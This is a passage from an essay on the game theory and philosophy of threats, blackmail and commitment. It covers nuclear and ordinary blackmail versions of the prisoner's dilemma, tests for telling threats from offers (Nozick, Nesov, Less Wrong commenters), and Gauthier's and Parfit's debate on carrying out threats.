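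The baron would have the same trouble if the countess had to pay to learn his tactic. She would expect him to extort her and leave her with about 1, and she can get 1 by defecting without paying to look. Kovařík and colleagues proved more generally that if the second player sees the first player's action before replying, letting the first player pay to learn the second's probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both. The theorem assumes that the second player never gives a reply that is worse for both players than some other reply. The plain dilemma satisfies this assumption, but the bomb violates it.

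Alice can keep some of the profit if she has a safer way to lend. Kovařík and colleagues add an option of partial trust, which earns each player $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs Alice only $25,000 if it defects. The robot cannot tell which kind of trust she has chosen. If its cooperation rate falls below about 88%, she prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he lowers the rate no further. At that rate full trust still earns her almost $6,000 on average, and if simulation is cheap, the game has an equilibrium in which both make a profit. The countess has no such intermediate option.

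Changing the payoffs would protect her better. One commenter on Armstrong's sequel compared the bombs to marriage, in which two people who would each like to cheat, but would suffer more if the other did, arrange for infidelity to be punished. Another commenter objected that a prenuptial agreement works differently because it transfers assets from the cheater to the wronged spouse, so nobody has to harm himself to punish the cheater.

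Suppose a court makes a lone defector in the dilemma pay the cooperator 2.5. Each player then gets 2.5 if only one defects, so both do best to cooperate whatever the other does. The baron cannot extort anything by randomising, and he would gain nothing from a bomb, because no outcome now gives him more than 3. But this requires a court, and if the players had a court to enforce agreements, they would not have needed the baron's commitment.

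### Three policies for the countess

The countess can be extorted in all these games because she takes the baron's tactic as fixed and gives her best reply. Suppose instead that she has a policy, a rule that sets her action for each tactic he might adopt, and that he knows this policy when he chooses his tactic. In the plain dilemma she has sixteen policies, since she can answer each of his four tactics in two ways. The table compares three kinds of policy across the games. Refusing means not paying in the blackmail game and defecting in the other two.

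| Countess's policy | Blackmail | Prisoner's dilemma, without randomising | Nuclear prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give the best reply to his tactic** | 10, −10 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Ignore his tactic and always refuse** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate only with a copier, otherwise refuse** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If the countess ignores the baron's tactic, she is safe from blackmail, because he has no reason to threaten her, with or without a bomb. But she also gives up cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. She will defect anyway, so he gains nothing by copying her and defects too.

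If she cooperates only with a baron who copies her, she avoids the blackmail and keeps the cooperation. The baron gets 3 by copying her and at most 1 from any other tactic, because she defects in response. No tactic in the blackmail game counts as copying, so she never pays. The policy also works against a baron who randomises, because he would lose her cooperation if he set *p* even slightly above zero.

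In the plain dilemma without randomising, a countess who gives her best reply cooperates only with a copier, because copycat is the only one of the four tactics that makes cooperation worth her while. The policy of cooperating only with a copier differs from giving her best reply only when the baron has another way to make her cooperate, such as a bomb or a random device.

The political scientist Nigel Howard was probably the first to study policies like these systematically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Howard arranged games in levels, beginning with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. At the second level one player can choose a rule for responding to the other's action, as the baron does. At the third level the other player can choose a rule for responding to that rule. Mutual cooperation first appears as an equilibrium at the third level, when one player imitates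 and the other cooperates with an imitator but defects against the other three tactics. The baron would rather switch from copying to defecting at the second level, but at the third the countess would respond to the switch by defecting, so he would get 1 instead of 3.

The encyclopedia entry gives reasons to doubt that Howard's result settles how rational players should act. The players would have to agree on which level to play at, and on who imitates and who responds to the imitator. Each must also believe that the other will follow the announced rule, even when the other could do better by breaking it.

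That last difficulty is serious for the countess when the baron has a bomb. She needs no commitment to give her best reply, since that is by definition what she wants to do once she knows his tactic. She does need one to cooperate only with a copier, because if he has already bound himself to nuclear blackmail, following her policy destroys them both and gives her −100, while abandoning it gives her 0. The policy protects her only if he believes she will follow it and takes it as fixed when he chooses, which means she must now hold the superior epistemic vantage.

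Nothing in the model stops the countess from using that position to become an extortionist herself. She could threaten to set off her bomb unless the baron adopted trusting soul, and then defect against him for a result of (0, 5).

She also needs a way to recognize threats. The policy in the table specifies one acceptable tactic in advance, but a general rule would have to accept copying while rejecting both blackmail and nuclear blackmail. She could reject any tactic under which her best reply leaves her worse off than if nobody had made a commitment. Copying passes this test because it gives her 3 instead of 1. Blackmail fails because it gives her −10 instead of 0, and nuclear blackmail fails because it gives her 0 instead of 1. But the randomising baron's tactic also passes, because it gives her slightly more than 1.

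Another possible test is whether the baron would want to carry out his reply after the countess had refused. He would not want to reveal the affair or set off the bomb, so both kinds of blackmail fail this test. The randomising baron passes again, because he answers defection with defection, as he would without any commitment. To stop him, the countess must insist on a particular share of the gains from cooperation. In a symmetric game (3, 3) is an obvious choice, but in other games the players may disagree about what is fair.

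### Rocks and extortionists

Yudkowsky later gave a short argument for refusing threats in the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, quoted in the Less Wrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025). He argued that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. A rock does the same thing whatever anyone threatens, and behaving like one is simple and takes few resources. An agent that does worse than a rock should therefore behave like one.

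Yudkowsky imagined two programs that can read each other's code, or two political players with a record of doing what they say. One player could threaten to nuke unless the other cooperates, and then defect itself. It would make this threat only because it predicted that the other would respond by cooperating, so it would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent gains nothing from being able to respond to threats, but does gain from being able to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

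The countess who always refuses is a rock in this sense. If she instead gives her best reply, she does better than the rock in the plain dilemma (3 instead of 1) but worse in the blackmail game (−10 instead of 0) and the nuclear dilemma (0 instead of 1). If she cooperates only with a copier, she does at least as well as the rock in all three games, provided the baron chooses his tactic in light of her policy.

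Yudkowsky made an exception for opponents who want to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so. The 2025 post replied with an example of such an opponent, an extortionist who also nukes rocks to show everyone else that turning into a rock brings no advantage. He accepts the loss from nuking an occasional rock because he wants his other victims to keep believing that surrender is their best option. The post compared the result to hawk–dove, a game in which each player can fight or yield. Fighting is best against someone who yields, but if both players fight, they do terrible damage to each other. The extortionist has turned himself into a rock that always fights, so anyone who meets him gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by refusing.

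Whether this benefits him depends on how common rocks are. Suppose a fraction *r* of the people he meets are rocks, who always defect, and the rest give their best reply. If he threatens everyone, he gets 5 from each person who gives in and −100 from each rock, an average of 5 − 105*r*. If he copies everyone instead, he gets 1 from each rock and 3 from everyone else, an average of 3 − 2*r*. Threatening everyone gets him more only if *r* is below 2/103, or about 1.9%. If rocks are more common than that, threats are better only if punishing rocks produces enough new victims to make up for the loss.

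He could avoid the loss by finding out whom he is dealing with. One commenter proposed a "prudent extorter", who extorts only players who would give in. He cooperates with players who would refuse extortion but return cooperation, and defects against everyone else. Prudent extorters can cooperate with each other, and they leave rocks alone. But a prudent extorter refuses to give in to an extortionist who threatens everybody, and both are destroyed.

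Another commenter calculated how common such indiscriminate extortionists would have to be before a player should give in. In this version, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. A lone defector gets 15 and the cooperator 2, and the bomb leaves both with −100. The player faces an extortionist without knowing why he extorts. He may have adopted extortion because he predicted that this player would give in, and would have cooperated with a player who was going to refuse. Or he may extort people for some unrelated reason, such as an odd process of evolution or learning. Let *x* be the probability that his behaviour does not respond to the player's policy.

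A player whose policy is to give in gets 2 in either case. A player whose policy is to refuse gets −100 from the unresponsive extortionists, while the others never become extortionists and cooperate, which gives the player 10. Refusing is better if

−100*x* + 10(1 − *x*) > 2,

which means that *x* must be below 4/55, or about 7.3%. The commenter thought that unresponsive extortionists were unlikely to be so common.

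With the payoffs of the baron and the countess, the threshold is lower. The player gets 3 from cooperation and 0 from giving in, so refusing is better if −100*x* + 3(1 − *x*) > 0, or if *x* is below about 2.9%. A rock gets only 1 from the responsive players, because it defects against them even when they are willing to cooperate, so its threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A player who can accept offers can therefore gain by refusing threats in a more dangerous population than a rock can.

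The answer depends heavily on which extortionists count as unresponsive. An extortionist might expect nearly everyone he meets to give in, and think it worth risking nuclear war with the few who won't. He has a reason for his policy, but no single player's refusal would have changed his mind. The extortionist who nukes rocks as a warning to others is in a similar position. He can profit from threatening everyone as long as refusal is rare, and a player who meets him then does better to give in. If refusal is common, he loses by making threats and has reason to stop.

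The commenter replied that each player should estimate how much the other's way of deciding depends on his own, and act accordingly. The same applies to anyone thinking of becoming an extortionist, since others who reason the same way may reach the same conclusion, and then they will all nuke each other.

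## Telling a threat from an offer

To follow Yudkowsky's advice and respond to offers but not to threats, the countess has to tell them apart. An offer is roughly a proposal that, if accepted, leaves the receiver better off than if nobody had proposed anything. But it is often unclear what would have happened without the proposal, and some writers doubt that this is the right comparison.

### When a commitment is worth making

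Economists have mostly asked when threats and promises work. Klein and O'Flaherty (1993) formalized some of Schelling's ideas about them in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*. That paper assumes that players can commit, as Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) point out in *Credible Threats*.

*Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions* (van Rooij and Franke, 2012), citing Klein and O'Flaherty, describes a commitment as pruning a game tree. A player who commits to one response removes the branches where he would respond differently. When the baron commits to blackmail, he removes the branch where he stays silent after a refusal and the branch where he reveals the affair after a payment.

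Van Rooij and Franke then give conditions for a commitment to be worth making. A promise to reward an act works only if both players prefer the act with the reward to having neither. A threat to punish someone for not acting works only if both players prefer the act without the punishment to inaction with the punishment.

If we count the absence of punishment as a reward, these conditions are the same. All three of the baron's successful tactics meet them, because both players prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1) under copying, (10, −10) to (−100, −100) under blackmail, and (5, 0) to (−100, −100) under nuclear blackmail. Van Rooij and Franke separate threats from promises by whether the consequences are bad or good for the other person, which raises the question of what baseline to compare those consequences with.

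They also mention that someone who has received a promise can insist that the speaker keep it, but nobody insists on being punished. This difference separates the promise from the threat within a tactic better than it separates whole tactics, because blackmail also includes a promise, and a countess who has paid can insist on the baron's silence.

### Normal and moral baselines

According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) is still the most important modern work on the subject. Nozick used the word "baseline" for the situation with which we compare a proposal. A statistical baseline is what people would normally expect to happen, and a moral baseline is what morality requires to happen. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat by either standard, since people normally don't shoot others for keeping their money, and ought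 not to.

In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he tells the slave that he will not beat him the next morning if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave or own him. Nozick's solution was to compare the proposal with whichever of these two courses of events the receiver prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

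In the blackmail game, the baron would normally stay silent, and a lover presumably ought to, so his demand is a threat on both the normal and the moral baseline. The same is true of nuclear blackmail. In the plain dilemma, players with these payoffs normally defect, so copying the countess's move is an offer that raises her payoff from 1 to 3. But if the baron ought to cooperate whatever she does, the moral baseline would let her get 5 by defecting. She would prefer that baseline, so Nozick's rule would make copying a threat.

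Nozick's rule was meant to identify coercion, and someone who refuses everything it counts as a threat can choose badly. If the slave refuses, his owner beats him as usual. Or suppose a child is drowning, and the only person able to help demands $1,000 from an onlooker for the rescue. Larks, a commenter on Less Wrong, raised this case and thought it seemed like blackmail, even though the child would drown if the rescuer did nothing. The moral baseline explains why it seems like blackmail, since people ought to rescue drowning children for free. But if the rescuer would otherwise have walked past, an onlooker who refuses to pay lets the child die.

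The statistical baseline has its own problem, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before. According to the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt's objection is that the merchant is making a poorer offer and has not threatened anyone.

Ordinary blackmail is also a problem for the moral baseline because the threatened act may be permissible. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting a crime wrongs nobody. Some philosophers therefore add that a proposal can be illegitimate because the threatened act and the demand are improperly connected. This fits common opinion about blackmail, but a player can't apply it to a payoff matrix without knowing which connections are improper.

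### Why the default should matter

Vladimir Nesov's Less Wrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) begins by defining blackmail relative to a default, which is what would have happened if the blackmailer had decided not to blackmail the target. His decision to blackmail her leaves her with two options that are both worse for her than the default, and one of them is better for him. In ordinary bargaining, the options she receives are better for her than the default.

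For the baron's tactics, this definition gives the same answers as comparing what the countess gets from her best reply with what she would get if nobody made a commitment. Both kinds of blackmail are threats, and copying is an offer.

Nesov asked why the default should have this special role. Once the baron has made his threat, the countess can only pay or refuse, and neither choice will bring about the world in which he said nothing. She might equally regret that the Flying Spaghetti Monster (a joke deity) has not given her $1,000. But she seems to need a default, because without one, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, as in Nesov's example of the "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

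Nesov hypothesized that "blackmail" may describe how a situation feels to people, rather than a simple property of a decision problem. On this view, the feeling arises once their minds have concluded, by a calculation they do not understand, that they should not cooperate. If so, the advice not to respond to blackmail does little to help a player decide, since the player must already have solved the problem to apply the word.

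One commenter replied that the two impossible worlds differ in what could have brought them about. If the countess had convincingly committed to refusing, the baron would not have threatened her, but no commitment of hers would have created the monster. This explains why a default is useful, but Nesov was looking for a formal rule for deciding what else would have been different if the baron had kept quiet, and the reply does not give one.

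Another comment proposed that a player is being blackmailed when she wishes the situation were not happening and does best by making it as unlikely as possible. A critic objected that this also describes the blackmailer. For example, a baron who commits to setting off a bomb if refused accepts ruin in that case to make refusal less likely.

A more practical suggestion was to ask whether the target wants to be approached, as a trader's customer does and a blackmailer's victim does not. Because the baron decides whether to approach the countess, she can discourage blackmail by committing to a response that would make it unprofitable. She cannot treat a trader this way without losing a trade she wants, since even a monopolist who insists on 99% of the profit has to leave her something.

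### Comparing the result with the equilibrium

Another commenter on Nesov's post proposed a test that replaces the default with the game's Nash equilibrium, which can be calculated. The test applies to two-player games with only one such equilibrium. Player 1 makes a credible conditional threat, and player 2, who has made no prior commitment, gives the best reply. If this leaves player 1 better off and player 2 worse off than in the equilibrium, player 1 is being "too pushy".

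The test flags blackmail but allows copying. The commenter also tried it on a prisoner's dilemma in which only player 1 has a bomb. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium in that game, and the test also flags nuclear blackmail.

The test can also identify a threat that looks like a gift. *Game Manipulators* (2023) gives an example in which an outsider makes a binding proposal to a player called Row, who is about to play a game against Column. Without the outsider, Row would get 10 euros. Under the proposal, he must either pay the outsider 3 euros or accept a bonus of 2 euros whenever he plays an action called Top. With the bonus, Top becomes Row's dominant action, and in the resulting equilibrium he gets only 6, including the bonus. He prefers to pay the fee and keep 7, so the outsider can extort 3 euros from him by threatening to give him the bonus.

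The test requires a single equilibrium. When both players have bombs, as in Armstrong's version of the nuclear dilemma, mutual bombing is a second equilibrium. If one player sets off a bomb, the other gets −100 whatever they do, so they gain nothing by changing their action. We can exclude this equilibrium by ruling out any action that is never better than another and sometimes worse, but that adds a step to the test. The commenter had no proposal for games with several equilibria, such as bargaining games. Larks mentioned a firefighters' strike, in which the union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering people.

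Blackmail has more than one equilibrium if we treat the commitments as moves. Suppose the baron chooses whether to commit to the threat, and the countess chooses how she would respond to it.

| | Countess would pay | Countess would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron threatens** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron does not threaten** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the target would pay, the blackmailer does best to threaten, and if he threatens, she does best to pay. But if she would refuse, he does best not to threaten, and she then has no reason to change her policy. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria, so the players cannot use equilibrium alone to settle whether she should start with 0 or −10.

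A Less Wrong writer used a two-by-two matrix of this kind to argue that blackmail is essentially a game of chicken (also called hawk–dove). In both games, a player known to be committed can make the other yield. The writer acknowledged that the matrices differ. In chicken, a player who expects the other to yield gains by standing firm, but the countess gets 0 from either policy if the baron makes no threat.

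One critic objected that blackmail is a sequence of decisions, with more than two actions at some stages. Someone who learns a secret can publish it, keep it secret or demand money. The target may propose a different payment, and the blackmailer may take the money and publish anyway, or demand more later. The writer answered that players who choose complete policies are in effect choosing at the same time. The critic accepted that reliable commitments would make the choice simultaneous, but thought the payoffs would still be too complicated to fit the matrix.

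### A target who does not respond to incentives

Baselines and equilibrium payoffs both measure what happens to the target. Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls theories that do this "coercee-focused". A different approach starts with what the proposer would have done if he had not believed that the target could respond to incentives. If the target would have been better off in that case, his proposal is a threat.

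Armstrong collected test cases in *Semi-open thread: blackmail* (2013). In one, a manufacturer agrees to make a car for £100. The buyer much prefers black paint, which costs £1, and assumes that nobody would choose green, which costs £150, so the contract does not mention the colour. The manufacturer then commits to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. A commenter called this blackmail because the manufacturer would have no motive to use green paint if the buyer were a rock.

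In the drowning child case, the rescuer's demand for $1,000 is blackmail if he would have saved the child for free had he expected no payment. If he does not care about the child, he is selling a service. An onlooker who follows this test pays the indifferent rescuer, so the child survives. The onlooker refuses to pay the other rescuer, who has no reason to demand money if he expects a refusal.

The difficulty is to say what an unresponsive target does. One commenter asked whether such a person responds to random numbers, subliminal messages or pie. Another pointed out that the onlooker might be someone who gives away $1,000 by default. In the baron's games, we can compare an unresponsive countess who always refuses with one who always complies. (Refusing again means not paying or defecting.)

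| Baron's tactic | Her payoff under the tactic | If she always refused | If she always complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail** | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Copying** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Nuclear blackmail** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The test gives the expected answers if we compare the countess with one who always refuses. But if we compare her with one who always complies, neither kind of blackmail makes her worse off, so neither counts as a threat. Armstrong made the same objection using an automated rock that offers £10 when someone talks about green paint. He argued that defining a rock is much the same as defining the status quo.

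Armstrong made the problem harder in a 2013 story. The countess owns the left sandal of a winged pair, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The baron remembers seeing the right sandal in a shop and hurries to buy it so he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it himself, and she would rather have bought it from the shop.

Suppose the shop charges 5 silver pieces, the baron charges 20, and the sandal is worth 50 to the countess. She gains 30 by buying from him but would have gained 45 at the shop. If he had expected her to refuse, he would have left the sandal in the shop. Both the equilibrium test and the unresponsive-target test therefore seem to classify him as a blackmailer, although most people would call him a middleman. But if an unresponsive countess would not have gone shopping either, she would have gained nothing, so his resale is an offer.

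Whether this is a threat or an offer also depends on when we begin the comparison. Once the baron comes back with the sandal, the countess can gain 30 by buying it or nothing by refusing. If she had been known to refuse resellers, she would have kept the extra 15 if she could reach the shop, but missed out on the 30 if she could not.

Armstrong kept changing the story to remove any clear starting point. In one version, the baron already owns the shop and cancels a plan to give its contents to charity. In another, the baron has a god make a new sandal, which keeps the god too busy to make one for the buyer. Later, the baron commits to killing his prize kangaroo if he sells for less than 20 pieces, having spent 19.98. In each case, the baron acts only to influence what the buyer will pay, and she would rather he did not, but the same is true of much hard bargaining.

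### Acquiring a taste for harm

A simpler test avoids these questions because it depends only on what the proposer wants. A commenter on Nesov's post classified proposals by each player's preferences between two actions. In both blackmail and an offer, the target would rather refuse, but prefers complying to the penalty for refusal. The two differ in whether the proposer would want to carry out that penalty anyway. Applied to the baron's tactics, this test again separates both kinds of blackmail from copying.

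Another commenter pointed out that punishing criminals is blackmail by this definition, since a government would rather not pay for prisons. The definition also fails for someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave one alone. It classifies him as a trader because he would like to carry out his threat.

Someone who wants to extort money therefore has a reason to acquire harmful preferences. Suppose the baron develops a taste for scandal, so that revealing the affair gives him a payoff of 5 instead of −100. He now reveals it whatever the countess does, even without a commitment, and the result is (5, −100). If he then proposes to stay silent in return for 10, both do better, with a result of (10, −10). The proposal passes the equilibrium test and the unresponsive-target test. He even has to commit to staying silent, since he could get 15 by taking her money and revealing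 the affair anyway.

The change has the same effect as the blackmail tactic when judged by his original preferences. It brings him 10 if she pays and −100 if she refuses. A countess who accepts all offers therefore gives him a reason to change his preferences.

In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller notes that a sadist's threats are credible, so appearing sadistic can be a good strategy. Schiller distinguishes a threat, which changes the game, from a warning, which gives information about the game the players are already in. The distinction blurs when people announce what they themselves will do. Schiller imagines someone on a rope bridge who already believes he will push anyone who tries to cross, and who says so when another person steps onto it. He may be warning of a settled fact or making a threat he could still decide not to carry out.

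Making a threat can also make the threatener want to carry it out, which makes the threat credible. Dufwenberg and colleagues study a game in which one player can share money or grab most of it, and the other player, the threatener, can accept a grab or punish it. Sharing gives the threatener 13 and the first player 7. Accepting a grab gives the threatener 3 and the first player 17, and punishing it leaves both with 0. A threatener who cares only about money will accept a grab, because 3 is better than 0.

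In one model, a player becomes frustrated when he can no longer get as much as he expected. If he expected 13 but the other player grabs 17 and leaves him at most 3, his frustration is 10. His utility is his own money minus θ × 10 × the other player's money, where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt the other player. Accepting the grab is worth 3 − 170θ to him, and punishing it, which leaves both players with nothing, is worth 0. He therefore punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected the grab, he would feel no frustration and would accept it. When he threatens to punish a grab and both players believe the threat, he comes to expect sharing, so a grab would frustrate him and he would want to carry out the threat. In an experiment by the same researchers, threats deterred players from grabbing and made costly punishment more common.

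The commenter who proposed the unresponsive-target test foresaw that people could acquire harmful preferences to get around it, and suggested starting the comparison earlier, by asking what the baron would have become if he had never expected anyone to respond to incentives. He would have had no reason to acquire his taste for scandal, so he would have stayed silent, and his proposal is therefore blackmail. A baron who has always enjoyed scandal might have the same payoffs and make the proposal in the same words, but it would be a genuine offer because he would have revealed the affair anyway.

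Suppose a fraction *n* of barons have always enjoyed scandal, the rest will acquire the taste only if the countess is going to pay, and she cannot tell the two kinds apart. If her policy is to pay, every baron demands money and she gets −10. If her policy is to refuse, only the barons who have always enjoyed scandal reveal the affair, and she gets −100*n* on average. Refusing is better if *n* is below one in ten.

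An outside buyer can give the baron the same motive without changing his character. A commenter in Armstrong's thread imagined a tabloid offering the baron $100,000 for the countess's letters, and the baron letting her buy them for $50,000 out of friendship. The commenter thought ordinary speakers would still call this blackmail. But a commitment to refuse would not help her, because he would sell the letters to the tabloid. The same commitment would help her against a baronet who had similar letters and would have to pay to publish them.

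## Gauthier on keeping agreements and carrying out threats

The models described so far assume that a player can bind himself to a tactic, for example with a contract, a penalty or a program that others can read. The philosopher David Gauthier asked whether a rational person could do the same just by forming an intention. In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence and in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that it can be rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would bring a better result. The same argument implied that it can be rational to carry out a threat that has already failed. Gauthier withdrew the conclusion about threats in 1994, but the rule he replaced it with also excludes some kinds of cooperation.

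### Intentions that pay

On the standard theory of rational choice, an action is rational if the agent believes it maximizes her expected utility. An intention is rational only if it is to perform such an action. Philosophers in this debate call someone who reasons this way a straightforward maximizer.

Gauthier pointed out that an intention can influence other people before anyone acts on it. The philosopher MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, reduces Gauthier's early theory to two principles:

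- An intention is rational if forming it maximizes the agent's expected utility.
- An action is rational if it maximized the agent's expected utility to form the intention to perform it.

Gauthier called a person who follows this theory in dealing with others a constrained maximizer. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued in his 1986 book that it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people who share the disposition, because this brings the highest utility one can get in practice. In this argument, once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

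MacIntosh's 2013 paper applies the theory to a prisoner's dilemma with several stages.

1. Each player chooses a strategy for making decisions.
2. Each acquires a disposition to follow that strategy.
3. The players meet and try to read each other's dispositions.
4. Each has the chance to promise cooperation.
5. They separate, and each cooperates or defects.

The players rank the outcomes as they do in the ordinary dilemma. A straightforward maximizer defects at the last stage whatever she has promised. The other player can see this when they meet, so he defects too, and both get 1.

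Now suppose she intends to cooperate with any player who will cooperate if and only if he sees that she has this intention. When she meets such a player, both cooperate and she gets 3. When she meets a straightforward maximizer, she defects and gets 1, as before. Forming the intention maximizes her expected utility, so it is rational by the first principle. Cooperating at the last stage is also rational by the second, although she could get 5 by defecting.

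She would do better still if she could seem trustworthy and then defect. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit recalls making this objection and Gauthier replying that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. How translucent they must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose a sincere promise always convinces the other player, and an insincere one convinces him with probability *m*. The expected payoff is 3 for a sincere promise and 5*m* + 1(1 − *m*) = 1 + 4*m* for an insincere one, so sincerity is better only if insincere promises convince him less than half the time.

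### The deterrence paradox

The deterrence paradox comes from Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). In MacIntosh's version, the leader of a superpower faces an enemy who may launch a nuclear attack. She wants only to minimize the total harm to everyone. The best outcome for her is no attack, the next best is an attack without retaliation, and the worst is an attack followed by retaliation. The enemy can read her character, so she cannot bluff. The two will never meet again, so retaliating would not deter anyone later.

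Suppose no attack is worth 0 to her, an attack without retaliation is worth −100, and an attack with retaliation is worth −200. Suppose also that her intention to retaliate would cut the chance of an attack from 90% to 5%. Her expected utility is 0.9 × −100 = −90 without the intention and 0.05 × −200 = −10 with it, so she has a strong reason to form it. But if the enemy attacks anyway, she gets −200 by retaliating and −100 by holding back.

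On the standard theory, retaliation is irrational. If nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, a rational agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, even though that intention would protect everyone. On Gauthier's two principles, forming the intention is rational because it maximizes her expected utility, and retaliating is therefore rational too.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs Gauthier's reasoning from the intention to the act. Forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it benefits the leader, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliation must be rational too. But the argument also works in reverse. If we start from the premise that pointless retaliation is irrational, then the leader cannot rationally intend it, however much the intention would help her.

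In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis insisted on judging the intention and the action separately, "each on its own merits", so it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier answered that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit replied that such a policy does not require those actions, because the intention deters the enemy and the retaliation is only an unwelcome side effect of having that intention.

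Gauthier's principles apply equally to the baron who blackmails the countess. With Armstrong's payoffs, the threat is worth making if the chance of her refusing is below one in eleven. If she refuses, it is rational for him to reveal the affair, even though each of them loses 100 and he gains nothing by it.

Some critics took the result about retaliation as a *reductio ad absurdum* of Gauthier's defence of cooperation. According to MacIntosh, they objected that retaliation was morally monstrous, and that it was plainly irrational for someone to knowingly bring about the outcome she most wanted to avoid. Gauthier's defenders could not easily answer them by accepting his view of cooperation and rejecting his view of retaliation, because both involve what MacIntosh calls, in another paper, "a maximizing commitment to a non-maximizing action".

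### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit had raised a similar objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If people can read each other's dispositions, a person may benefit from being disposed to keep promises. But a person may also benefit from being a threat-fulfiller, who carries out threats whatever the consequences, or a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to them. Parfit thought Gauthier's argument for acting on the disposition to keep promises would apply to these dispositions too.

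In Parfit's example, two people who can read each other's characters live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and repeatedly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, because he reasonably expects that this will stop the threats and preserve his freedom. But in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. According to Gauthier's early theory, it is rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse, even though he knows he will die. Gauthier accepted this conclusion in *Morals by Agreement*.

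The theory therefore justifies the countess's refusal to pay even after the baron has bound himself, a result Yudkowsky wanted from a theory of rational choice. But it also justifies the baron's revelation. If each reasonably expected the other to give in, both follow the theory correctly and end up at (−100, −100).

Parfit agreed that acquiring such a disposition can be rational, but denied that this makes acting on it rational. He illustrated the difference with a case adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats can no longer influence him. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts are irrational, even though it was rational to take the drug.

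Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy acts now have only bad effects, but they still result from a disposition that is good for the man to have. They are therefore rational by Gauthier's principles, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

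### Gauthier's revised rule

Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he returns to Hume's two farmers, each of whom would gain from the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. He does not care about his neighbour, but he is a poor liar, and she will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her later. He cannot do this if he expects to have better reason not to help.

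Gauthier needed a rule under which the farmer would honour this assurance, but which would not require people to honour every assurance. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier calls such an assurance foolish and thinks it is rational to break it.

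However, an assurance need not be the best possible one to be worth keeping. Suppose a man offers $100 for an object that is worth more than that to him, but the owner would have taken $50. He has offered more than he needed to, but he is still better off paying than if he had made no offer. If he broke his word whenever he found he could have got a better bargain, nobody would deal with him.

Under Gauthier's revised rule, it is rational to act on an intention only if doing so leaves the agent at least as well off as he would have been had he never formed the intention.

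1. Consider only the actions that he could have intended when he made the commitment, and find the best of them.
2. Work out how well his life would go if he took that action.
3. Work out how well it would have gone if he had made no commitment.
4. If the commitment still leaves him at least as well off, take the action. If not, do whatever is best now.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a second mover who has promised to return cooperation gets 3 by keeping the promise. Without the promise, the first mover would have defected and both players would have got 1. The second mover therefore cooperates, although defecting would now bring 5.

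Gauthier applied the same reasoning to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay someone a million dollars if that person intends at midnight to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She gets the money before the morning, whether or not she drinks. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational and that a rational person therefore could not intend to do it. Gauthier thought she should drink, because the money and a day's illness are better than neither.

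Gauthier argued that it would be worth the agent's while to spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in her mouth, ready to deliver the toxin, if the scholar accepted this as evidence that she intended to drink it. Deciding to drink it would be an easier way to get the million. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's solution because he denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

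### Why the revision rejects threats

Gauthier's example of a threat is another story about farmers, two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing because she knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. He threatens to let it fall into disrepair if she stops.

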